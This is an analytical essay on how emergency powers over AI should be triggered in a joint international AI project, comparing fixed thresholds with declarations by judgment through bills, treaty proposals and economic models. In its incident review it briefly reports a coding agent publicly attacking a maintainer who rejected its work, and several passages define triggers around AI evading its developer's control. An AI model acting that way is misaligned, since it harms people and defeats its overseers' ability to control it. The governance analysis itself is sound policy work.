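# Fixed triggers or declarations by judgment: how emergency powers over AI should be invoked

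## What an emergency clause in a joint AI project would do

An emergency clause suspends an organisation's normal procedures for a limited time under stated conditions. In a joint AI project, where several governments or companies share the major decisions about development, the clause would mainly suspend vetoes, which let one member block a decision the others want. It would apply during a rival breakout, when an outside developer is rapidly approaching an AI capability that would be dangerous or would give that developer a decisive lead. The two main ways to trigger the clause are a measurable condition written in advance and a declaration of emergency made at the time by a designated person or body.

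No joint project of this kind exists, though governments have lately discussed jointly supervising AI developers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Anyone drafting an emergency clause for a joint project has to work from designs that exist only on paper, national bills written for other purposes, and older institutions outside AI.

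### Compute, training and evaluation

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Developers set them by training, in which computers repeatedly pass data through the model and adjust the weights. Running the trained model, called inference, takes further computing each time someone uses it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without training it.

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies. Compute indicates only indirectly what a model can do, so developers and outside testers use capability evaluations, which test a model's abilities, especially in dangerous fields such as biological weapons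 or hacking.

### Why partners want vetoes, and why a rival strains them

States that join a common organisation risk losing votes on things that matter to them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a trade-off set out by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. Raising the majority needed for a decision lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted, but raises "decision costs", because more states have to agree. Under unanimity, the highest threshold, states join readily but then find it hard to decide anything. The review also reports that, in a dataset of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, small organisations and security organisations were more likely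 than others to use unanimity, as NATO does. A joint AI project is likely to be both small and concerned with security, so its members would probably ask for something similar.

Member countries would also have a particular reason to want a veto over deployment, or over what the model is trained to do. A country that puts money, chips and researchers into a joint project helps to create a system that its strongest partner might then take over, and a veto protects against that.

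Slow decisions do little harm while the project is well ahead of everyone else. Much of the case for a joint project rests on this lead, since a developer with no close competitor can pause for months to test. A rival breakout removes that margin. The rival may then catch up while one member withholds consent, and the members who want to move will say that the veto endangers everybody, including the member using it. They may be right, but alarm also gives the strongest partner its best excuse for taking control, which the vetoes were meant to prevent. An emergency clause has to work both when the danger requires fast action and when it is a pretext for a takeover, and it can be hard to tell these situations apart from inside the project.

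### The most detailed design: "Intelsat for AGI"

The fullest public blueprint is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the note as unfinished and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s.

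Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their role in the chip supply chain. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy equity but could not vote.

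In the plan described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. This is meant to let the US run the project day to day while giving the other members real influence over a small number of major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, limits on the values and aims given to it, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether an outside country is in good standing, and enforcement of the agreement.

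On those figures the US has a veto over major decisions, because the other holders together have only 48%. The rule that six of the nine founders must agree doesn't give any other founder a veto, because blocking a decision would take four refusals. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out that rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and only shares with voting rights counted, the US would then hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions by itself under the treaty.

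The draft treaty has no emergency clause, and it is not obvious what one would need to suspend. The list of major decisions does not include starting a larger training run, so the US could apparently order one by simple majority, provided it stayed within a safety policy approved by a two-thirds vote. Partners could hold up later decisions on deployment, weight release or action against an outside country. Forethought also proposes two physical safeguards against an American takeover: data centre kill switches that the leadership of every founding member can reach and, if the technology allows, encrypted weights split among the founders so that decrypting them requires two thirds to agree. A clause that changed only the voting rule would leave both safeguards in place, so a partner that lost the vote could still use a kill switch.

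The original Intelsat had a way around a blocking minority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, under which the US began with about 60% of the votes but needed a further 12.5% for fourteen important decisions, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, covering satellites, budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if 60 days passed without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently, and the US still needed allies. The lower requirement applied once the 60 days had passed, and nobody had to establish that there was an emergency. Members took most decisions unanimously, so there is little evidence of how the rule worked under strain. Sixty days might also be far too long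 in a race between AI developers.

### Judging in advance or at the time

A fixed trigger is a measurable condition, written in advance, that opens emergency authority when it occurs. Its drafters decide what counts as an emergency, so when the time comes someone only has to check whether the condition has been met. William MacAskill's proposed convention on AI is of this type, because defined capability thresholds would set it in motion. With a declaration, a named person or body decides at the time whether an emergency exists. The drafters choose who will judge but leave the criteria open. California's recommendations of November 2026, for instance, would let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model "in an emergency", according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency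 AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, points out that such wording is a standard of judgment and not a measurement.

Many real texts fall in between. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by the Democrat Ted Lieu with a Republican co-sponsor, lists the incidents that would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to act. One is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. These thresholds are numerical, but someone must still decide that the system caused the deaths. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This trigger leaves much more to the official's judgment.

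### Three steps that drafters run together

Invoking an emergency power involves finding the fact, opening the authority and choosing the response. Finding the fact means establishing what has happened, for example that a rival has started a training run of a certain size. Under a fixed trigger, the formal finding is called certification, and the body that gathers and judges the evidence is called the assessor. Opening the authority is the legal step, in which the vetoes lapse or an official gains the power to give orders. Choosing the response means deciding how to use that authority.

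The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the Secretary control of all three steps. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred. That determination activates the emergency powers, and the Secretary then chooses a "proportionate" response, ranging from suspending one user's access to shutting the system down. A company can petition against the order within 48 hours, but the petition goes to the same Secretary and does not suspend the order. Courts become involved only afterwards. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who acts, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Such questions are easier to answer when a text handles each step separately.

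Drafters can separate the finding that an emergency exists from the response to it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led effort, uses fixed triggers only for reporting. The project must inform those above it when it reaches compute thresholds or sees signs of worrying capabilities, and they then decide what to do. Drafters can also fix the response in advance and leave the finding to judgment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its proposed treaty against superintelligence describes a council that starts with the US and China and decides by unanimity, so each has a veto. If the head of the council's technical body judges that there is an emergency, that official may change key thresholds for up to thirty days before the council has to approve, but may not take any other kind of emergency action.

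A project therefore has to choose between a fixed trigger and a declaration at more than one point. It might want an independent assessor to establish the facts, a written rule to activate the emergency powers, and a member vote to choose the response.

### Powers to stop and powers to proceed

Nearly all current proposals for AI emergency powers would let someone stop a model. They include the Kill Switch Act, the California recommendations and the FRONTIER Act. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bureau of AI adds the SAFE AI Act, outlined on 19 November 2026, which includes emergency authority to stop dangerous models. None of these is law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI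 Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu still hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act in the closing session of Congress. The US government has already stopped models by other means, through export controls the Commerce Department issued in June 2026 that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

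To act against a rival, a joint project would need an emergency clause that lets it proceed over a partner's veto. Its members might use the clause to deploy a model early or to cut the rival off from AI trade, which is itself a major decision under Forethought's design. MIRI's thirty-day rule is closer to such a clause than the national bills are, because it lets an official act without the consent of members who hold vetoes, but it belongs to a treaty meant to restrain AI development.

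Like a stopping power, an emergency clause benefits from rules about who signs a finding, how soon someone reviews it and when the authority expires. But evidence for invoking the clause is harder to get. A regulator who wants to stop a company's model can demand that company's records, and the Kill Switch Act provides subpoenas for this, whereas an outsider with strong reasons for secrecy holds the facts about a rival breakout. Mistakes may also be harder to reverse. An official who wrongly shuts down a model deprives its users of a service, sometimes at great expense, but can usually switch it back on. A project that wrongly overrides a veto may release weights that nobody can recall, even after the emergency expires. The member most eager to proceed may also be the one reporting the emergency, which creates a conflict of interest.

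### An example

Suppose a joint project has five members, A to E. A supplies most of the chips and manages the work day to day. B and C can each veto deployment and any shortening of safety tests; D and E vote without a veto. The project has a new model with three months of testing left. A's intelligence service then reports that an outside rival has begun a training run that will use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the project has ever used. A wants to use the new model at once to speed up the project's research. B refuses. C wants to see the evidence, and A replies that showing it would expose a source.

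If the emergency clause has a fixed trigger at 10^27 FLOP, the members must find out whether the rival has crossed that line. A run that has just begun has used only a small part of its planned compute, so the clause should specify whether planned compute counts. If the clause provides for a declaration, the named body can act on the report whatever the size of the run, or decide that even a run that large is not an emergency. In either case, somebody has to judge A's report and decide whether early deployment is the right response.

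The report could be mistaken, or the run could be real but produce an unremarkable model. In either case, suspending the vetoes would be a false alarm, meaning that emergency authority was invoked when there was no emergency. The rival could also reach a dangerous capability with compute well below the line, while B and C keep using their vetoes as the agreement allows. That would be a missed emergency, and so would a correct finding that came after the rival had finished.

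## The case for fixed triggers

Supporters of fixed triggers want the members of a joint project to define an emergency when they negotiate the emergency clause, before they know which rival will appear, who will want to act and who will want to wait. In the five-member example, B might one day veto action, but it might equally want to act while C refuses. While B does not know which position it will be in, it has some reason to accept a definition that would be fair in both. Once the rival's training run has begun, every member knows which definition suits it, and its partners know this too.

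A fixed trigger also saves time, because the members agreed on what counts as an emergency when they signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds set in advance in AI developers' own plans start prepared measures automatically, "avoiding the chaos of formulating responses during a crisis". The clause is also harder to invoke on a pretext, because a member that wants to set the vetoes aside has to produce a figure that its partners can dispute and can't simply call the situation grave. Veto holders therefore have a reason to sign. B can see before joining when it would lose its veto, which it couldn't do if that depended on someone's later sense of urgency.

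### Why good judgment can still break the bargain

The most developed argument for binding rules comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that even a government that shares the public's goal and knows exactly how its policies work can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government could commit to never building dams and levees there, people would stay away. But people know that once houses stand on the plain, it will be sensible to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if the government always allowed copying, people would have little reason to invent.

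The mathematics needs two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) the goal they share. The public looks ahead, so its first decision depends on the policy it expects later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Its second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that plans everything in advance chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

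By the second period, x₁ is in the past. A government that chooses again then sets only the first two terms to zero and drops the third, which captures how the expected policy shaped the earlier decision. The new choice matches the original plan only if the third term is zero. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

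Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, names two conditions for the problem to arise. Expectations about later policy must influence what people do now, and what they do now must affect others. A joint AI project meets both. Whether B contributes chips and researchers today depends on what it expects to happen to its veto, and every other member gains if B contributes. Once B's researchers are at work, though, the promise of a veto has already brought B in, and A sees only the veto's drawbacks.

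An example with invented numbers illustrates this. If B stays out, A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B joins and keeps its veto except in real emergencies, A gets 10 and B gets 4. If B joins and A overrides the veto whenever that seems useful, A gets 12 and B loses 2. Once B has joined, A does better by overriding. B can work this out beforehand, so it stays out, and A gets 5 instead of the 10 it would have had if it could bind itself.

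A written trigger can serve as that binding promise. Kydland and Prescott's rules may depend on observable circumstances, so "the veto lapses if a rival's run passes 10^27 FLOP" is one of their rules. The trigger also binds B. A may have joined only because B agreed to give up its veto in a real emergency, and when one comes, B will be tempted to argue that it doesn't qualify.

The promise is worth little if A can rewrite it. If a simple majority can amend the clause, a member with 52% of the votes, like the US in Forethought's design, could change the trigger just when it wanted to invoke the powers. The economic argument is also strongest against letting A itself declare an emergency. It is weaker against letting a judge do so, provided the judge gains nothing from lifting the veto and B believes that.

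In a well-known reply that Stokey describes, Barro and Gordon argued in 1983 that a government facing the same choice repeatedly may keep its word to protect its reputation, even with full discretion. I don't expect this to help much in a breakout, which may happen only once and could leave A so far ahead that it no longer needs its partners' trust. Stokey also favors rules because officials are sometimes short-sighted, greedy or misguided, and a rule that is hard to change limits the damage they do. In Stokey's model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments come to power at random, and a simple rule can be the better choice if the short-sighted kind is likely enough. Members of a project that lasts several years cannot know who will govern A when the clause applies.

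### Tripwires and what became of them

AI developers began writing triggers for themselves in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first policy of this kind. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the general form an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X (the tripwire), the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if necessary.

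Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to rest on a plausible threat that could emerge fairly soon and that would be hard to guard against. The possible damage had to be very large, which he put at a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. His six candidates cover four fields:

- helping a non-expert to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, or helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging ones
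- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, or greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself.

He also wanted each tripwire to be specific enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For the first candidate, a model might have to coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but no harder test would be practical, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume that the model may well have the capability and act accordingly.

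The last candidate is the closest to a rival breakout, since a developer that can automate AI research may pull ahead quickly. But Karnofsky's commitment restrains a developer, as do the stopping powers in the national bills, so a joint project would have to adapt it into a trigger for responding to a rival. His test of difficulty still applies, in that the project doesn't need a trigger if it can answer the rival with a step that no member would veto.

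When Karnofsky wrote in December 2024, three leading developers had relatively detailed frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that a year later, twelve companies had published one, while eight of the twenty that had promised to do so at the 2024 Seoul summit had not. Lawmakers took up the idea too. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 asks developers to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

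In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could let risk grow unnoticed. The episode fits Kydland and Prescott's argument, because a developer that could rewrite its own trigger did so. Supporters can fairly conclude that somebody else should have the power to change the trigger. But competition put the commitment under strain, and a joint project would face the same pressure during a breakout.

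### What the line should measure

Central bankers have faced a version of this choice. Stokey discusses work by Atkeson and Kehoe on a bank that can steer either the exchange rate, which the public sees directly, or money supply growth, which it doesn't. If the bank can bind itself, it should pick whichever is more closely linked to inflation. Otherwise, the exchange rate may be better even if its link to inflation is somewhat looser, because the public can see whether the bank keeps its commitment.

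AI thresholds involve a similar trade-off. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare thresholds based on training compute, capabilities and risk. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide and still easier to assess than risk. Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

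Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra protection, and risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. Fixing the acceptable level of risk first stops people from justifying a higher one after they see the estimate, but it may also tempt them to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, so their support for automatic rules has limits.

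A joint project that copied this division would open an inquiry when a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run was reported, but would keep the vetoes in place until somebody established what the rival's model could do. That protects B and C but gives up much of the speed that made a fixed trigger attractive, because a run that has just begun has not produced a finished model to test. Drafters who want a fast trigger would have to rely more on compute than Koessler and colleagues recommend.

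They would also have to choose a compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for international agreements that start regulating at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Domestic rules have mostly used higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, while President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and California's vetoed SB 1047 both used 10^26. MIRI's treaty also relies on compute limits. Any threshold goes out of date, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. One proposal would have the parties review theirs at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. If a committee can change the threshold that often, B has to trust the committee, and the trigger is less fixed.

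### What crossing the line sets in motion

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten (2024) proposed for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, attaches a drastic consequence to its trigger. Signatories, including at least the US and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would decide when that point had been reached. Developers could continue with general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which Barten gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors.

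A commenter on the post objected that this left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten agreed that others would have to work out a lot, including when to pause. The longer version by Scholefield and colleagues supplies some of these details. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold. They or other public bodies would test models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure a pause. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international research institute, so a joint project racing a rival could be ordered to stop.

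The only fixed trigger in this treaty is the compute threshold, and crossing it leads only to scrutiny. Stopping training requires a finding that rests on judgment. The treaty does set the consequence of that finding in advance, so the parties at least don't have to bargain over it during a crisis.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is more mechanical and uses triggers for reporting. Technical teams would report any worrying capabilities. They would also report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever "effective compute", which takes better algorithms into account, grew by a set factor. The precedents in companies' own frameworks were factors of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. The proposal sets the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to think. It also gives some evidence that advance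 arrangements save time. The US government set up a dedicated channel for critical intelligence in 1959, and within a year the time such messages took to reach the White House had fallen from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding capability thresholds to China's emergency system. Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases, and the thresholds would serve the first two, which cover preparation and early warning. A developer would have to name several dangerous capabilities that its current model does not yet have and state which protections each would trigger. Regulators could make this a condition of registering a model for public release. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be less effective against the most novel threats, and that they depend on good tests and on companies keeping their commitments.

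In all of these designs, the automatic consequences are fairly minor: a report, an audit or a protection that the developer has already planned. Halting work across a country is a major step and requires somebody's judgment. Suspending a partner's veto is also a major step, so these proposals offer less support for a fully automatic clause than their number might suggest.

### Ten incidents put through written criteria

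Written criteria also have to work on real events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents. The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Events on a short list lead to immediate escalation. For the rest, the assessor checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether containing it takes several countries, whether it does irreversible damage across borders, and whether it was a near miss that exposes others to the same failure.

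Five incidents met the criteria for "escalate": a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a flood of sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence. Two met the criteria for an alert, which calls for sharing information or support: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The criteria excluded the other three. In an alleged ricin plot, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Military targeting systems were outside the scope. In the third, OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI was not a cause of the attack.

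The first two of those exclusions should concern anyone drafting a clause to respond to a rival's breakout. The breakout may well be a military programme, and its first signs will probably be unconfirmed, so a joint project that adopted these criteria unchanged could discard the report meant to trigger the clause.

Gomez and colleagues trace the difficult cases to three layers. The bottom layer is data, meaning what anyone can detect and who can detect it. The middle layer is definitions, such as what counts as one incident and how to score a harm. The top layer is the trigger logic, with its thresholds and decision rules. A gap in one layer causes problems in the layers above it. In the five-member example, a compute trigger is useless if no member can see the rival's data centres, and the definitions don't settle whether planned or completed compute counts.

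The deepfake case shows how a gap in the definitions affects the result. Grok produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, but the case met the criteria for escalation only after the assessors grouped the images into one pattern. The paper also reports that neither this case nor the psychological harm reached level 4, the level needed for escalation, in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those scores up, so somebody had to decide that the total was severe enough.

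Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian operations. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even full access to every developer's records would not have revealed the pattern. A state-backed rival would probably be no easier to detect.

The split of five, two and three shows that written criteria work best on a sudden, severe event with a clear cause. It does not give an error rate, because there is no independent record of which incidents deserved escalation. The exercise is also small, the team tested criteria it had designed itself, and other assessors might have judged some steps differently.

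### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Many existing rules require confirmed harm before they apply. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as treating the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and the EU's AI Act as mostly working the same way. A developer may see the weights leave its servers, but the harm happens later on someone else's machines. Gomez and Machado (2026) warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene. A joint project would have the same problem if its rules required proof of a rival's decisive lead before its emergency powers took effect.

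The reply is to set the trigger at an event that comes before the harm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza spreading among people. Gomez and colleagues would do the same for AI help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights and a developer's loss of control over its model. They think an early trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. A rival breakout could meet all three conditions. The clause might list the confirmed start of a run above a certain size, the theft of the project's own weights, or evidence that a rival has automated AI research.

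An early line can also be too easy to cross. Rivals keep improving, so a level of compute that signals an emergency this year may be ordinary the next, and a trigger fixed at that level would then leave the vetoes suspended permanently. Gomez and colleagues faced the same problem with continuous harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, and suggest triggering on an abnormal change in the rate of harm. A joint project could similarly trigger on a jump in a rival's compute well beyond its recent growth. Knowing what growth is normal would require years of reliable figures.

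The comparison with disease also has limits. A government must report a case of smallpox to the WHO, but that is a much smaller step than taking away a partner's veto. The report also comes from the country that has the patient, whereas in the example the first report of the rival's training run comes from A.

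## The case for declarations by judgment

The World Health Organization could put smallpox on its list because doctors already knew the disease well, but nobody has yet seen a rival breakout. A drafter describing one would probably start with a very large training run. But a rival could also find a method that needs a tenth of the compute, steal the project's weights, train a model cheaply on another developer's outputs, or put thousands of copies of an existing model to work on AI research. Each possibility would need its own trigger, and the list would still have gaps. Supporters of declarations would therefore wait until an emergency occurs to describe it.

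Some published thresholds were already out of date when they appeared. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes a United Nations body that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme. It lists training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days among the technical signs of AGI. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, so the threshold is about 8.6 × 10^22 operations. By 2020, OpenAI had used more than three times as many to train GPT-3, which was far from AGI. An emergency clause with that trigger would have suspended the vetoes as soon as it took effect.

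Evidence about a rival also comes in pieces. A's intelligence service might learn of chips moving through a third country, a new power line to a remote site, a dozen researchers who have stopped publishing, and an overheard remark about a test result. None of these shows that anyone has passed 10^27 FLOP, and a fixed trigger depends only on the facts written into it. An experienced panel could decide that together they are alarming. Gomez and colleagues' severity scale could not add up moderate harms in this way. But people who add up weak signals can also see a connection between four unrelated events.

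Suppose the rival's run uses only 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but a better training method makes it as dangerous as a run ten times larger. If B and C see the danger too, they can choose not to use their vetoes, and nobody needs an emergency clause. But if C, D and E agree with A while B disagrees, B can still use its veto because the rival hasn't reached the threshold. A must then either accept a missed emergency or break the agreement, and breaking it would be easy because A supplies most of the chips and manages the work. B would then lose its veto anyway, and would not get the notice, written reasons, review and expiry that a lawful declaration could have provided.

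Governments that lack a suitable power improvise. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the June 2026 export controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public altogether. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government had to scramble, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. The US had no purpose-built emergency power over AI at the time, so the episode is only indirect evidence about what happens when a fixed trigger fails. Still, a member of a joint project that owned the chips and feared the rival might well improvise in that situation too.

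### Rare events and the cost of precise rules

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the standard economic account of this choice in a 1992 article, *Rules versus Standards*. For Kaplow, rules and standards differ in whether someone works out what the law requires before or after people act. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles this in advance. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards both how fast the driver went and how fast was too fast.

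A precise traffic rule takes lawmakers work to write, but drivers, police and courts can then apply it with little effort. A standard is easier to write, but everyone who has to predict or apply it must work out what it requires each time. Precise rules are therefore worth writing when cases are frequent and alike, as they are on a motorway. When cases are rare or differ greatly, lawmakers writing precise rules would spend most of their effort on situations that never arise.

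A simple sum shows how this applies to a joint project. Let k be the number of kinds of breakout that the members want to cover, F the cost of working out a precise trigger for each, n the number of breakouts that actually happen, a the cost of applying a trigger and j the cost of judging a breakout from scratch. Fixed triggers are cheaper if

kF < n(j − a).

Suppose there are ten kinds of breakout, and writing a trigger for each takes six weeks of expert work, or 60 weeks in total. If applying a trigger takes one week and judging from scratch takes nine, each breakout saves eight weeks. It would take eight breakouts for the triggers to save more time than they took to write, and the project may never have more than one.

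Two other parts of Kaplow's account are less helpful to the case for declarations. First, people can find out what a rule requires before they act, and B wants exactly that when it decides whether to join. Second, Kaplow pointed out that the usual complaint about crude rules compares a simple rule with a subtle standard, although lawmakers can write an elaborate rule and courts can apply a standard crudely. The case for a declaration therefore has to rest on how rare and unfamiliar breakouts are. The bluntness of 10^27 adds little to that case, since drafters could attach conditions to the number.

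The sum also counts a week of work in a calm year the same as a week during a breakout. Nine weeks of analysis could use up all the time available to respond, unless the project keeps enough experts ready to do it in a few days. A declaration saves effort during negotiations but requires it during the breakout, when time is short. Kaplow's reasoning does allow for learning, since a decision under a standard can serve as a precedent. After one real breakout, the members would know much better what fixed triggers to write down.

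Drafting costs matter less than mistakes in any case. Let p be the chance that a reported breakout is real, L the cost of a missed emergency and K the cost of a false alarm. If judges miss fewer real emergencies than a fixed trigger but raise more false alarms, a declaration does better when

p × (extra emergencies the trigger misses) × L > (1 − p) × (extra false alarms the judges raise) × K,

where both "extras" are differences in error rates. Take p as 10% and L as 100. If the trigger misses half of all real emergencies and the judges a fifth, the left side is 3. If the judges raise false alarms in 25% of harmless cases and the trigger in 5%, the right side is 1.8 when K is 10, and the declaration wins. It is 3.6 when K is 20, and the trigger wins. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. But they show why people who agree about the rival can still disagree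 about the clause: B, which would bear much of the cost of a false alarm, will put K higher than A does.

### A declaration power in detail: Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains one of the most fully drafted declaration powers for AI. The power is to stop a model, not to set aside a veto, but most of its procedure would carry over to a joint project. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

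The bill has not become law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month. Democrats then made large gains in the November elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Unless the bill passes before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

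**What counts as an emergency.** The Secretary of Commerce may act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that is not publicly available, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Lawful federal government activity does not count. "Imminent" is defined only as "present or impending", with no number of days and no minimum probability.

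Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must come with a technical assessment that applies them. But Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary who hasn't published any doesn't have to provide an assessment. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

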